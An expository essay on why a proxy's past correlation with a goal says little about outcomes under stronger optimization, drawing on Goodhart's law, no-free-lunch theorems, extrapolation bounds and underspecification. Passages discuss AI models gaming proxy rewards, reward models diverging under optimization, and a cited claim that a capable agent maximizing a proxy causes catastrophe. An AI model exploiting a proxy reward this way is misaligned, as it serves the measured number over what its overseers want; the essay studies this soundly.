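# Why a correlation between a proxy and a goal does not show what stronger optimization will do

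## The claim, its terms and the argument for it

A proxy is something people measure and optimize because they cannot easily measure their actual goal. Exam marks stand in for learning, and height can stand in for basketball ability when a scout has no time to watch every teenager play. People usually trust a proxy because it has correlated with the goal, meaning that the goal has tended to be high when the proxy was high. That correlation alone does not show what will happen when someone raises the proxy far beyond its past levels.

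Over the heights that scouts ordinarily meet, taller is better. Marginal Revolution's *What percentage of 7-footers are in the NBA?* (2012) quotes an estimate that an American between 6'6" and 6'8" has a 0.07% chance of playing in the NBA, the top North American league, while someone of seven feet or more has a 17% chance, about 240 times as high. (The estimate is shaky. Nobody has counted American seven-footers, and the figure behind it, fewer than 70 men between 20 and 40, comes from extending a curve based on national height statistics.)

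Sultan Kösen, a Turkish farmer and the tallest man alive at 251 cm (8 ft 2.8 in), is at the far end of the trend. According to Guinness World Records' *Sultan Kösen* (2025), a tumour on his pituitary gland caused his growth, he played briefly for the club Galatasaray but was too tall for basketball, and he now steadies himself with canes or crutches. He is 8.8 inches taller than the former NBA centre Yao Ming, by Guinness World Records' comparison, and more than a foot taller than Shaquille O'Neal. However precisely a scout measured the correlation between height and skill among professionals, he would learn nothing from it about a man of Kösen's height, because that height comes from a disease rather than the ordinary growth that made the professionals tall.

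### Terms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats the goal G and the proxy M as functions of the state of the world. Each possible state s has a goal value G(s), which the person choosing a state cannot see, and a proxy value M(s), which she can see.

The correlation people usually report is Pearson's:

r = Cov(M, G) / (σ_M σ_G)

The correlation r is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the data lie exactly on a rising straight line. It depends on the collection of cases, so a different collection can give a different r even if height affects play in the same way. Because r is an average over the collection, rare cases barely change it. Take a million cases with r = 0.8, rescale both quantities to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and add one case in which M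 is 8 and G is −8. The correlation falls only to 0.7999. If M follows a normal distribution, the highest of the other million values will be near 5, so anyone who picks the case with the highest M will pick the added one, despite its extremely low G.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, tracks the Pearson correlation between proxy reward and true reward over a sliding window of training. It treats a value near 1 as healthy and a drift towards 0 or below as a sign that the proxy has failed. This is a sensible way to monitor training, since the window moves along with the model, though it requires a measure of the true reward, which people who use proxies often lack. But each value covers only the model's recent behaviour, so a value near 1 does not show that the proxy will still track the true reward later in training.

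The *operating range* is the region of proxy values and situations from which the data come. There are two ways to leave it. *Extreme selection* means choosing the existing cases with the highest proxy values. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection with a threshold c: the chooser keeps only the states where M(s) ≥ c, and a higher c means stronger selection. *Intervention* means setting a variable from outside, which replaces whatever normally determines it. Setting the proxy to the value m is written do(M = m). A scout who searches the country for its tallest player is selecting. A coach who puts his team in thick-soled shoes is intervening on their measured height, and we would not expect their play to improve, even if every new measurement is within the league's usual range.

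An *optimization regime* is a method and strength of optimizing the proxy, which together determine the distribution of outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalizes this with a parameter λ for optimization pressure and a distribution of outcomes for each value of λ. Someone about to optimize a proxy harder needs to know the average of the goal G under the new regime, but the correlation r describes the current one.

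### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures now grouped under Goodhart's law into four kinds, which often occur together.

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. The goal comes out lower than the proxy suggested, though still higher on average than it would have been without selection.
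- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Either the relation was always more complicated than the model that people fitted to ordinary cases, or a different process is at work out there, as with Kösen's tumour.
- Causal: someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and the action breaks the link behind the correlation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.
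- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the proxy. The standard story, possibly a legend, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

Demski and Garrabrant also use basketball, but to illustrate regressional failure. A team drafted on height alone will probably be better than a random one, but predictably worse than someone would expect if they assumed the general trend held as strongly for the selected players. They relate the difference between extremal and regressional failure to the classical difference between extrapolation (estimating beyond the observed points) and interpolation (estimating among them).

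The parallel is rough, because if M and G have a joint normal distribution, the regressional shortfall follows the same formula at every proxy value, including values far beyond any observed. It is still useful because it reflects what a statistician can do about the problem. She can measure how noisy the proxy is within the operating range and discount her expectations accordingly, but she has no measurements beyond that range. Demski and Garrabrant add that the breakdown may not be visible at all under weak optimization, so a proxy can pass every mild trial and then fail abruptly. They also think the four kinds tend to appear in order as optimization gets stronger, starting with regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If they are right, success in handling noise is poor evidence of success in handling the other three.

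### The argument

The inference at issue is that, because the proxy M and the goal G were correlated in the data, raising M much further will raise G. The argument against it has four premises, and the fourth builds on the other three.

1. Data from the operating range constrain the relation between proxy and goal only in that range.
2. Strong optimization changes the distribution of cases, by extreme selection, by intervention or by both.
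3. Many hypotheses about the relation fit the data equally well and disagree about the new distribution.
4. So preferring one of these hypotheses needs support that the correlation does not supply.

If all four hold, the correlation by itself does not show what stronger optimization will do.

Premise 1 may sound too strong, since people learn about unseen cases from seen ones all the time. They do so with the help of an assumption, for instance that the relation is a straight line or that it changes slowly. The premise concerns data without such help. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the exact condition, which in slightly different notation runs as follows. Let w be a full account of how the world works, D(w) the distribution of data that this world would yield under a given scheme of observation, and T(w) the quantity one wants to know, which for present purposes is the average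 of G under the new regime. The data can settle T only if

D(w₁) = D(w₂) implies T(w₁) = T(w₂)

for every pair of worlds still in the running. If a single pair violates the condition, then more data of the same kind will not settle the matter, and neither will a bigger model or more computing power.

A search for the highest value that is much larger than the original sample will almost always end outside the sample's range, although it may end only slightly outside. Suppose a scout has records on 1,000 players and then searches a million others, from the same population, for the tallest. The chance that the winner is taller than everyone in the records is 1,000,000/1,001,000, or 99.9%, because each of the 1,001,000 people is equally likely to be the tallest. This holds for any distribution of heights, as long as there are no ties. Intervention can leave the operating range without producing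 any unusual value. When players wear thick-soled shoes, their measured heights may be familiar, but the distribution of G under do(M = m) need not match the distribution of G among players who happened to measure m. Causal models make this difference precise. The argument is about strong optimization because mild optimization may shift the distribution so little that premise 2 does not apply.

For premise 3, two hypotheses are enough to see the problem. Let a be the highest proxy value in the data, and suppose it is positive. H₁ has G = M + noise everywhere. H₂ agrees with H₁ up to a, but beyond a it has G = 2a − M + noise, so that the goal falls as fast as it used to rise. Both give exactly the same probability to any data set in which no M exceeds a. By Bayes' rule, such data therefore leave the odds between them where they were:

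P(H₁ | data) / P(H₂ | data) = P(H₁) / P(H₂)

At M = 3a, H₁ predicts a goal value of 3a and H₂ predicts −a. Hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if, like these two, they agree within the observed range, or if they differ there by too little for the data to tell them apart. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) points out that for any finite window of data, infinitely many processes agree within the window to any fixed tolerance and disagree arbitrarily outside it. Something like H₂ is closer to the truth for height and basketball, even though H₂ looks contrived and most people would bet on H₁.

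That bet on H₁ needs a reason other than r, which is the same under both hypotheses. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, make the general point that any method that makes meaningful predictions starts from an *inductive bias*, a preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well, and that this bias comes from outside the data. Their argument relies on no-free-lunch theorems, which show that a learner that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. According to *Statistics in the Age of AI*, a new design for collecting data, stronger assumptions or external evidence can help when the data cannot settle a question. If none of these is available, one can change the question or report the whole set of answers that the data allow.

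### What the argument does not claim

The claim is consistent with some correlations holding under stronger optimization. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports results in which optimization stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the proxy's error, meaning that extreme values are more common for the goal than for the error. Limited optimization can also be useful where unlimited optimization is not. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves, within its own model, that for any limit, however low, on the information a proxy may carry about the true reward, some proxy within that limit will improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. In the same model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information.

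The argument leaves correlations useful as evidence. A high r in a large sample counts strongly against every hypothesis on which M is unrelated to G in the operating range, and it supports decisions that stay within that range. A scout who prefers men of seven feet to men of six and a half, for example, is acting on good evidence. The correlation can also be evidence about cases outside the range for someone who already believes, on grounds other than r, that relations which hold in one range usually hold a little beyond it.

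Extrapolation can also be reasonable. Past sunrises do not logically imply another one tomorrow, as Ebtekar and colleagues note, but people are right to expect one. One could object that the argument proves too much, because if it applies to sunrises, it is an old philosophical worry about induction and no special reason to distrust proxies.

I think the complaint is half right. The logical gap is the same whether we are predicting a sunrise or the result of optimization, but the new cases arise differently. Tomorrow's sunrise will come from the same process as all the earlier ones. An optimizer selects for high M, even where M is high for reasons unrelated to G. For example, a search of the world for height alone leads to a man with a pituitary tumour. Optimization therefore doesn't move outside the data at random, and it may well lead to the cases where the proxy is most misleading.

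Defenders of the inference can accept all of this and still hold that the missing support can come from a prior over hypotheses, structural assumptions about the relation between the proxy and the goal, or knowledge of the mechanism that connects them.

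## No-free-lunch theorems and what they prove

The no-free-lunch theorems show that data alone, however much is collected, cannot justify relying on a proxy without priors, assumptions or mechanisms. People also cite these theorems for a much stronger conclusion, that no way of extrapolating from data is better than any other. If that were true, critics would be right to distrust any proxy under stronger optimization, but they would also have no reason to expect bread to keep nourishing them.

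### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the underlying problem in 1748, using bread as an example. Past loaves have nourished us, so we expect the next one to do so too. This is an inductive inference, which Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, defines as a step from the observed to the unobserved or to a general law. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume asks what supports this step. Logic alone does not, because there is no contradiction in something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. Experience does not either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume still relied on such inferences in practice, but he could not find a foundation for them.

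The American philosopher Nelson Goodman added a second difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called an object "grue" if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same evidence, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after t. So even if we knew that the future would resemble the past, we would still have to decide in which respect.

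The date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to dismiss it, because whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if observed before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen". H₂, the hypothesis that the goal starts to fall just past the highest recorded proxy value, has the same structure as "grue", since it also predicts a change exactly where the evidence stops.

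### Counting the functions that fit

Ebtekar and colleagues give a version of the problem that takes only counting to prove. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and an unknown function assigns one output to each input. Someone observes the function at j of the inputs. A function that fits these observations has no freedom at those j inputs and complete freedom at the other n − j, so kⁿ⁻ʲ functions fit. Now choose an unseen input and any one of the k outputs. A function that fits the data and also gives that output has freedom at only n − j − 1 inputs, so there are kⁿ⁻ʲ⁻¹ of these. Their share is

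kⁿ⁻ʲ⁻¹ / kⁿ⁻ʲ = 1/k

Whatever the observations were, the functions that fit them are split equally among the k possible outputs at any unseen input. A Bayesian who starts by giving all functions equal probability will therefore still give each output a probability of 1/k at every unseen input. Guessing and testing does not help either, because if someone draws functions at random from those that fit until one also passes a test on fresh inputs, that function's values at all the remaining inputs will still be random.

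In their worked example, n and k are both 19, the inputs and outputs run from 0 to 18, and the observations are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. What is f(0)? About 288 quintillion functions fit, and about 15 quintillion of them give each possible answer. Most people would guess f(x) = x, so that f(0) = 0. A rival is

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where one keeps only the remainder after division by 19. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the rival fits perfectly. At 0 the product is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9.

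The usual defence of f(x) = x is that it belongs to a smaller family. There are 361 straight lines ax + b in this arithmetic and 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and a larger family is more likely to contain a member that fits three points by luck. Nineteen of these polynomials fit the data, one for each possible value of f(0). Ebtekar and colleagues answer by constructing another family of 361 functions, x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which contains the rival and no straight lines. Each family of 361 has exactly one member that fits the data. Someone who starts with the lines will conclude that f(0) is 0, and someone who starts with the other family will conclude that it is 9.

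The second family is rigged, because Ebtekar and colleagues copied its leading terms from the rival. But the size of a family only helps show how easily luck could produce a good fit, not which family contains the truth. Preferring low-degree polynomials is not a safe general rule either. The function that equals 0 for inputs up to 9 and equals 10 for all larger inputs is very easy to describe, but a low-degree polynomial fits it badly.

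Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting proof also applies to arguments from past success, such as the argument that straight lines have worked well before. For proxies, the equivalent argument would cite other measures that kept tracking their goals when people pushed them hard. Each past problem had one of kⁿ possible functions as its answer, so we can number those functions and treat a series of problems as a single function that assigns one of the numbers to each place in the series. By the counting proof, however many problems someone has solved, each of the kⁿ functions is the answer to the next problem in an equal share of the remaining possibilities.

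Past success therefore cannot ultimately justify an inductive bias. It supports the bias only for someone who already expects new problems to resemble old ones, which is the same circularity Hume found in using past experience to justify induction.

Evolution is subject to the same limit. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs. Each day the creatures face one input x, and only those with f(x) = x survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors fit the data. But if the original population contained every function in equal proportion, only one in 19 survivors will get through a fourth day with a new input, the same rate as on the first day. They argue that real creatures do better because nature produces simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones, so the starting population was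 not uniform.

### Wolpert's theorem

The best-known no-free-lunch theorem in machine learning is David Wolpert's, from 1996. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it for a learner that sorts things into two classes, such as tasty and untasty bowls of oatmeal. A learning algorithm here is any rule that takes a sample of labelled bowls and returns a label for every possible kind of bowl. Wolpert scores it only on the kinds that were not in the sample. As long as the sample leaves some kinds out,

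average error on unseen cases = 1/2, for every learning algorithm.

The average covers random samples and all possible relations between a bowl's features and its label, including partly random ones, and weights these relations equally. The equal weighting applies only to the labels, so some kinds of bowl may turn up more often than others.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also give an example small enough to check by hand. On each of three mornings, a man guesses whether his oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on the previous mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is wrong half the time, so the rule "expect the same as yesterday" does no better than the rule "expect the opposite".

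Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. If so, cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the candidate that does best on held-out data, has no more formal justification than choosing the one that does worst. He wrote that some algorithms still do better in the real world because real problems are not uniformly distributed, but he was asking what anyone could prove without assuming that.

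The theorem also depends on counting each prediction as either right or wrong, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it may fail for other measures of error. Suppose the penalty in the 19-by-19 example is the square of the distance from the true value. The average penalty is then 30 for guessing that f(0) is 9 and 111 for guessing that it is 0, even though all 19 values are equally likely. Some guesses are therefore safer than others when the goal is measured on a scale. But this advantage does not come from the data, since 9 was already the safest guess before any observations.

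### The world is not uniform

The main objection is that Wolpert averages over a uniform distribution, an assumption that Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) call "completely misaligned with the real world" in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Almost all possible strings have little or no structure by this measure. For example, at most one in 512 has a program that is ten or more bits shorter than the string itself, so an average over all possible data is almost entirely an average over noise.

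Goldblum and colleagues prove their own no-free-lunch theorem on this basis. If the labels are uniformly random and the dataset is large enough, with high probability no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than chance, even on the data used to fit it. They also used trained networks to compress the real labels of several image and tabular datasets, and most compressed to far less than random labels would. In another experiment, they took tables on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image, and fed the images to a small network of a type designed for photographs. The network predicted the labels well, which suggests that data from unrelated fields share some structure.

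*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) had already identified the theorem's weak point, which is the assumption that all labellings are equally likely. Under that assumption, the training data are no evidence about the remaining labels, so the assumption already contains the theorem's discouraging conclusion. Someone who really held equal weights would be certain that observed cases carry no information about unobserved ones, even though equal weights may look like an absence of opinion.

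According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Wolpert anticipated the objection. He replied that the true distribution may well be uneven, but that it could be uneven in a way that favours any algorithm, so anyone who uses a particular algorithm must show that the distribution favours that one. They answer that Wolpert must also justify his equal weights, and that he has not done so. Without equal weights, his equivalence claim has no support. A weaker claim still holds, which is that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

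Goldblum and colleagues have not solved Hume's problem of induction, because the datasets they compressed also record past cases. This hardly matters in a dispute about proxies, where both sides rely on induction. A critic who points to Kösen's tumour, for example, assumes that pituitary tumours will keep affecting people as they have before.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, offers something more positive, a guarantee for learners with very flexible models. His advice is to rule no hypothesis out but to prefer the simpler ones among those that fit, which he calls a soft inductive bias. Give each hypothesis h in a countable collection a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. If the error on each case lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

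expected error ≤ observed error + √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2N]

where N is the number of independent cases. The truth need not be in the collection. Suppose a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million makes no mistakes on 10,000 cases. With 99% confidence, its error rate on new cases is then at most about 3%.

This rebuts the claim that the no-free-lunch theorems make learning hopeless, but it does not help someone who is about to optimize a proxy harder. The expected error in the formula is an average over the distribution that produced the data, and strong optimization changes that distribution. If someone fixes the turning point of H₂ in advance, and all the proxy values in the data turn out to lie below it, H₁ and this version of H₂ have the same observed error. If they also have the same prior weight, the formula gives them the same guarantee, although they make opposite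 predictions beyond the turning point. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the existence of unlearnable problems from a model's failure on cases unlike its training data or chosen to defeat it. Those are the cases that matter when a proxy is strongly optimized.

Even for cases like those in the data, the strength of the guarantee depends on the weights the user chose. If the user gave a hypothesis a tiny weight, the bound for it is uninformative until the sample is enormous. Ebtekar and colleagues note more generally that soft preferences cannot guarantee against overfitting unless they happen to suit the problem.

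### Guarantees relative to a model

Learning theorists can prove some procedures better than others, even though no algorithm has an absolute justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that most standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a *model*, which is the set of hypotheses the user is willing to consider. A Bayesian algorithm, for example, gives no output without a prior. Empirical risk minimization also needs a model, from which it picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the data. For models of a suitable form, theorists can prove that with enough data this method does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the model. They can prove nothing similar for a procedure that picks the hypothesis with the most errors.

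These proofs are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because they do not justify the choice of model. A later paper, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), says that an algorithm can have a justification relative to a model, but no model has an absolute justification. In the 19-by-19 example, minimizing errors is a sound procedure over either the straight lines or the rigged family, but it gives different answers because the models are different.

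The choice of model need not rest on a general assumption that nature is uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of a logical error. Every inductive inference requires some assumption, but it does not follow that they all require the same one. A scout who extrapolates from players of 210 cm to one of 225 cm needs to assume something about how height affects play over those 15 cm. This gives people a specific assumption to argue about, and a doctor or a coach could tell him whether it is plausible. Their reasons will rest on further assumptions, so this does not stop the regress that troubled Hume, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim that it does.

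The no-free-lunch theorems show that, without an inductive bias, data on a proxy and a goal support no prediction about the goal at proxy values nobody has observed. They do not show that every extrapolation is equally doubtful, because that would follow only if all functions deserved equal weight, and there is no good reason to think they do. Anyone arguing against correlational evidence must therefore also show that some hypotheses that fit the data, and are credible under a reasonable inductive bias, imply different results from stronger optimization.

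## Hypotheses that agree in range and diverge beyond it

Most people would reject H₂ because it has a kink exactly where the data stop. This is a good reason, since quantities usually change gradually, and assuming that the relation between a proxy and its goal is smooth makes prediction possible inside the operating range. But many gentle curves that turn downwards much later are also smooth and fit the data about as well as a straight line does.

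### What smoothness can and cannot do

Suppose a school uses the number of practice tests a pupil takes each week, M, as a proxy for how much she learns, G. Last year, each pupil averaged between 0 and 1 test a week, with pupils spread evenly over that range. The school is now considering 30 a week. Assume for now that a test helps a pupil equally whether she chose to take it or the school made her.

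Assume also that the relation is smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most 0.1 for each additional weekly test. If the school knew the average learning at M = 0 and at M = 1, a straight line between those points would be wrong by at most 0.0125 anywhere in between. Now suppose the school also knew that at M = 1 the average is 0.95 and the slope is 0.9. The average at M = 30 could still be anything from −15 to 69, because the slope can change with each test. Over 29 tests, a straight line extended from M = 1 could be wrong by as much as 0.05 × 29², or about 42, in either direction.

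Aguilar and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the first, there is no regularity, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, and nobody can learn anything from data, but they think no real machine-learning problem is like this. In the second, there is regularity and new cases come from the same range as the old ones. Learning works here because each observation gives information about nearby points. In the third, the regularity is the same but new cases come from outside the range. Learning can fail again, because regularity connects nearby points while extrapolation depends on distant ones. A school that jumps from one test a week to 30 is in the third situation.

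The remedies also differ. Assuming regularity solves the no-free-lunch problem, and data from a slightly wider range do not. Aguilar and colleagues argue that extrapolation is a problem such data can solve but an assumption of regularity cannot. A stronger assumption, such as that the relation is exactly a straight line, would help if it ruled out one of the competing hypotheses, but the school would need a reason to believe it.

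### A limit on every test

Aguilar and colleagues make this precise for two hypotheses. Take the difference between their predictions at each proxy value, square it, average the squares over the distribution of the data, and take the square root. If the result is at most ε, the hypotheses are *ε-observationally equivalent*. Suppose someone has n independent observations, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and uses any test at all to decide which hypothesis is true. The test has one success rate if the first hypothesis is true and another if the second is. Their Proposition 1 is that

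the lower of the two success rates ≤ Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The bound concerns the lower rate because a test that always answers "straight line" is always right when the line is true and always wrong when it is not.

For fixed proxy values, the proof treats the n goal values that each hypothesis predicts as a point in n-dimensional space. Let S be the distance between the two points. Noise scatters the observed values around the true point, and the best test chooses whichever point is nearer to them. It fails only if the noise moves them more than S/2 towards the wrong point, so it succeeds with probability Φ(S/(2σ)). The average of S² over random samples is at most nε². Each further increase in S² raises the success probability by less, so the average success probability is at most its value when S² = nε².

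In the school's case, consider these two hypotheses, with σ = 0.2:

- Linear: G = 0.95M + 0.0083 + noise
- Curved: G = M − 0.05M² + noise

Under the curved hypothesis, each extra test helps slightly less than the one before because each test takes some time away from lessons. Many teachers would find that more believable than a straight line. The linear hypothesis is the straight line that best fits the curve between 0 and 1.

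The predictions differ by 0.05(M − M² − 1/6), which averages to zero over the range. Since M − M² has a variance of 1/180, ε is 0.05/√180, or about 0.0037. The correlation between M and G is 0.81 under both hypotheses, and the two values differ by less than 0.0001.

With 100 pupils, the bound is Φ(10 × 0.0037/0.4) = Φ(0.093), or about 54%. No analysis of last year's records can therefore be much more reliable than a coin toss under both hypotheses. To reach 95%, the school would need about 31,000 pupils. Yet the two hypotheses give opposite advice about 30 tests a week:

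| Tests per week (M) | Linear prediction for G | Curved prediction for G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 9.51 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 19.01 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 28.51 | −15.00 |

On the curved hypothesis, learning peaks at 10 tests a week, and by 30 the pupils are going backwards.

More data help here, though not with H₁ and H₂, which agree exactly within the range and so leave the bound at 50% for any n. But detecting a curve with half the curvature, which peaks at 20 tests a week, would take four times as many pupils. With any number of pupils, some curve is too gentle to detect reliably, and strong enough optimization will push past that curve's peak.

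The bound also applies to cross-validation. The held-out pupils took between 0 and 1 test a week, like all the others. The whole procedure computes an answer from the n observations, so it counts as a test in the sense of Proposition 1. The same is true of training error and of error on a fresh sample from the same range, although a fresh sample increases n. Restricting the family to simpler hypotheses doesn't help either, as long as both candidates remain in it.

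### Sine waves and polynomials

Aguilar and colleagues also trained neural networks on 128 noiseless points of sin(x) between −π and π, then tested them between π and 3π. The first five terms of the sine's Taylor series form a polynomial of degree 9 that nearly matches the sine over the training range, with a typical gap of 0.0016. At 3π, though, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Two networks had the same architecture, but one received x as its input and the other received sin x and cos x. Within the training range, both had an average absolute error of 0.3% relative to the average size of the true values. Outside that range, the error was still 0.3% for the network given sin x and cos x, but 155.9% for the network given x.

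Periodic inputs work because they turn extrapolation into interpolation. Since sin x and cos x repeat every 2π, every test point has the same inputs as some point in the training range. But the researchers chose those inputs knowing that the true function was periodic. The same network's error outside the range was 99.8% when measured against the polynomial instead. The predictions of the network with the raw input levelled off rather than following the polynomial, which is another way of continuing the same data.

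This experiment shows that a network can fit its training range almost perfectly and still continue the function wrongly beyond it, even when the data contain enough information to rule out the rival. It does not demonstrate Proposition 1, because without noise even a tiny gap between two known functions is visible, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their bound places no limit on any test in this case. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the bound for the sine and the polynomial would be about 54%.

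The functions x² and 4ˣ⁻¹ are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and fairly close in between, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues took 150 noisy observations of x² between 1 and 2 and fitted straight lines after taking logarithms. Using logarithms of both x and y, which suits a power law, gave an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10, while using the logarithm of y alone, which suits an exponential, gave an error of more than 9,999%. The power-law fit also had the lower error inside the range, 1.0% against 3.2%, so anyone who compared the two fits there would have chosen correctly. Two hypotheses can therefore disagree hugely outside the range and still be distinguishable from data inside it, depending on n, ε and σ.

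Lower error inside the range can come with much higher error outside it. In a test on a periodic function of two variables, inputs with a frequency 10% too low gave an average in-range error of 0.004, compared with 0.008 for the correct frequency. Outside the range, the error was 0.258 for the low frequency and 0.008 for the correct one.

### Underspecification

Machine-learning researchers had encountered this problem in practice well before Aguilar and colleagues. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect, after an Akira Kurosawa film that has several coherent accounts and no definitive truth, as *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) explains. It is now more commonly called *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified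 when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models may behave very differently outside that distribution.

Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case numbers can therefore be used to estimate β − 1/D, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 1.1 with D = 1 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.1 a day. In the model, the share of the population infected at the peak is about 0.4% with the first pair of values and 30% with the second.

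D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so its equations were exactly right, but the forecast still depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started. This is a stronger case against trusting a good fit than H₂, because both forecasts come from the same accepted mechanism and neither involves a suspicious kink. Epidemiologists address this problem with other evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

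D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in real genetic data. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that a model can use one in place of another with little effect on its accuracy. The researchers built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice among such variants, and trained them on mostly British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. The models did about equally well on other British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between a model's performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the best model for British participants was almost no help in finding a good one for the others.

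D'Amour and colleagues accept that misleading training data, such as data with a pattern that exists only in Britain, can cause failures like these, but they point out that models trained in the same way should then all fail in the same way. Across several applications of deep learning, they found that changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets a network's starting point, could change how a model behaved on new kinds of cases. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) similarly reports that medical models with similar average performance can give different predictions for the same patient.

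Underspecification matters most directly when the model is the proxy. Developers of language models often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then optimize the language model to score highly on it. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on answers like those in their training data. They diverged on other kinds of answers, and their disagreement tended to grow during optimization because each language model became closely fitted to the reward model that guided it.

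If two reward models rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, at least one is wrong about which answer people would prefer. Developers can therefore combine several reward models and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the models may make the same mistake. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that combined reward models are more robust but still have some weaknesses that optimization can exploit.

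### Looking just past the boundary

The most direct remedy is to measure the goal slightly outside the old range. Aguilar and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows how much this can help. Suppose someone collects n_V observations from a strip just past the boundary, where the typical gap between the hypotheses is ε_V, and chooses the hypothesis that makes those observations more probable. The choice is correct with probability exactly

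Φ(√n_V · ε_V / 2σ)

This is the same expression as before, but it is now a success rate that a test achieves. The gap in the strip can be much larger than the gap in the range.

If the school spreads pupils evenly between 1 and 2 tests a week, ε_V is about 0.058, and about 130 pupils give it a 95% chance of choosing correctly between the line and the curve. Within the old range, it would have needed 31,000. The trial is also safe under either hypothesis, because even the curve keeps rising until 10 tests a week.

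As a corollary, if the gap grows by at least r for every unit past the boundary, and the observations are spread evenly over a strip of width δ, then ε_V is at least rδ/√3. A strip of width √3·ε/r therefore makes the gap in the strip at least as large as the gap in the range. But a gap of that size may still be too small to detect. If the gap in the strip were only as large as the school's ε of 0.0037, another 100 pupils would again give a success rate of about 54%.

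Aguilar and colleagues ran into this limit when they fit 200 slightly noisy observations of a sine wave between −π and 0 with four candidates: a periodic function, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and a straight line. Cross-validation chose the periodic function in 244 of 300 trials (81%) and one of the polynomials in the other 56. When they instead judged the fits on 100 points between 0 and π, the periodic function fit best in all 300 trials, but that interval was as wide as the training range.

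They then tried narrower strips. The corollary's minimum width was about 0.017, but with a strip of 0.02 the choice was correct only 57% to 69% of the time, worse than cross-validation. A strip of 0.16, about 5% of the training range, did slightly better than cross-validation with 25 points and was correct 90% of the time with 100. At 0.64, accuracy was about 99%. Their claim that widening the range by √3·ε/r "dissolves" the problem is therefore too strong when observations are limited and noisy.

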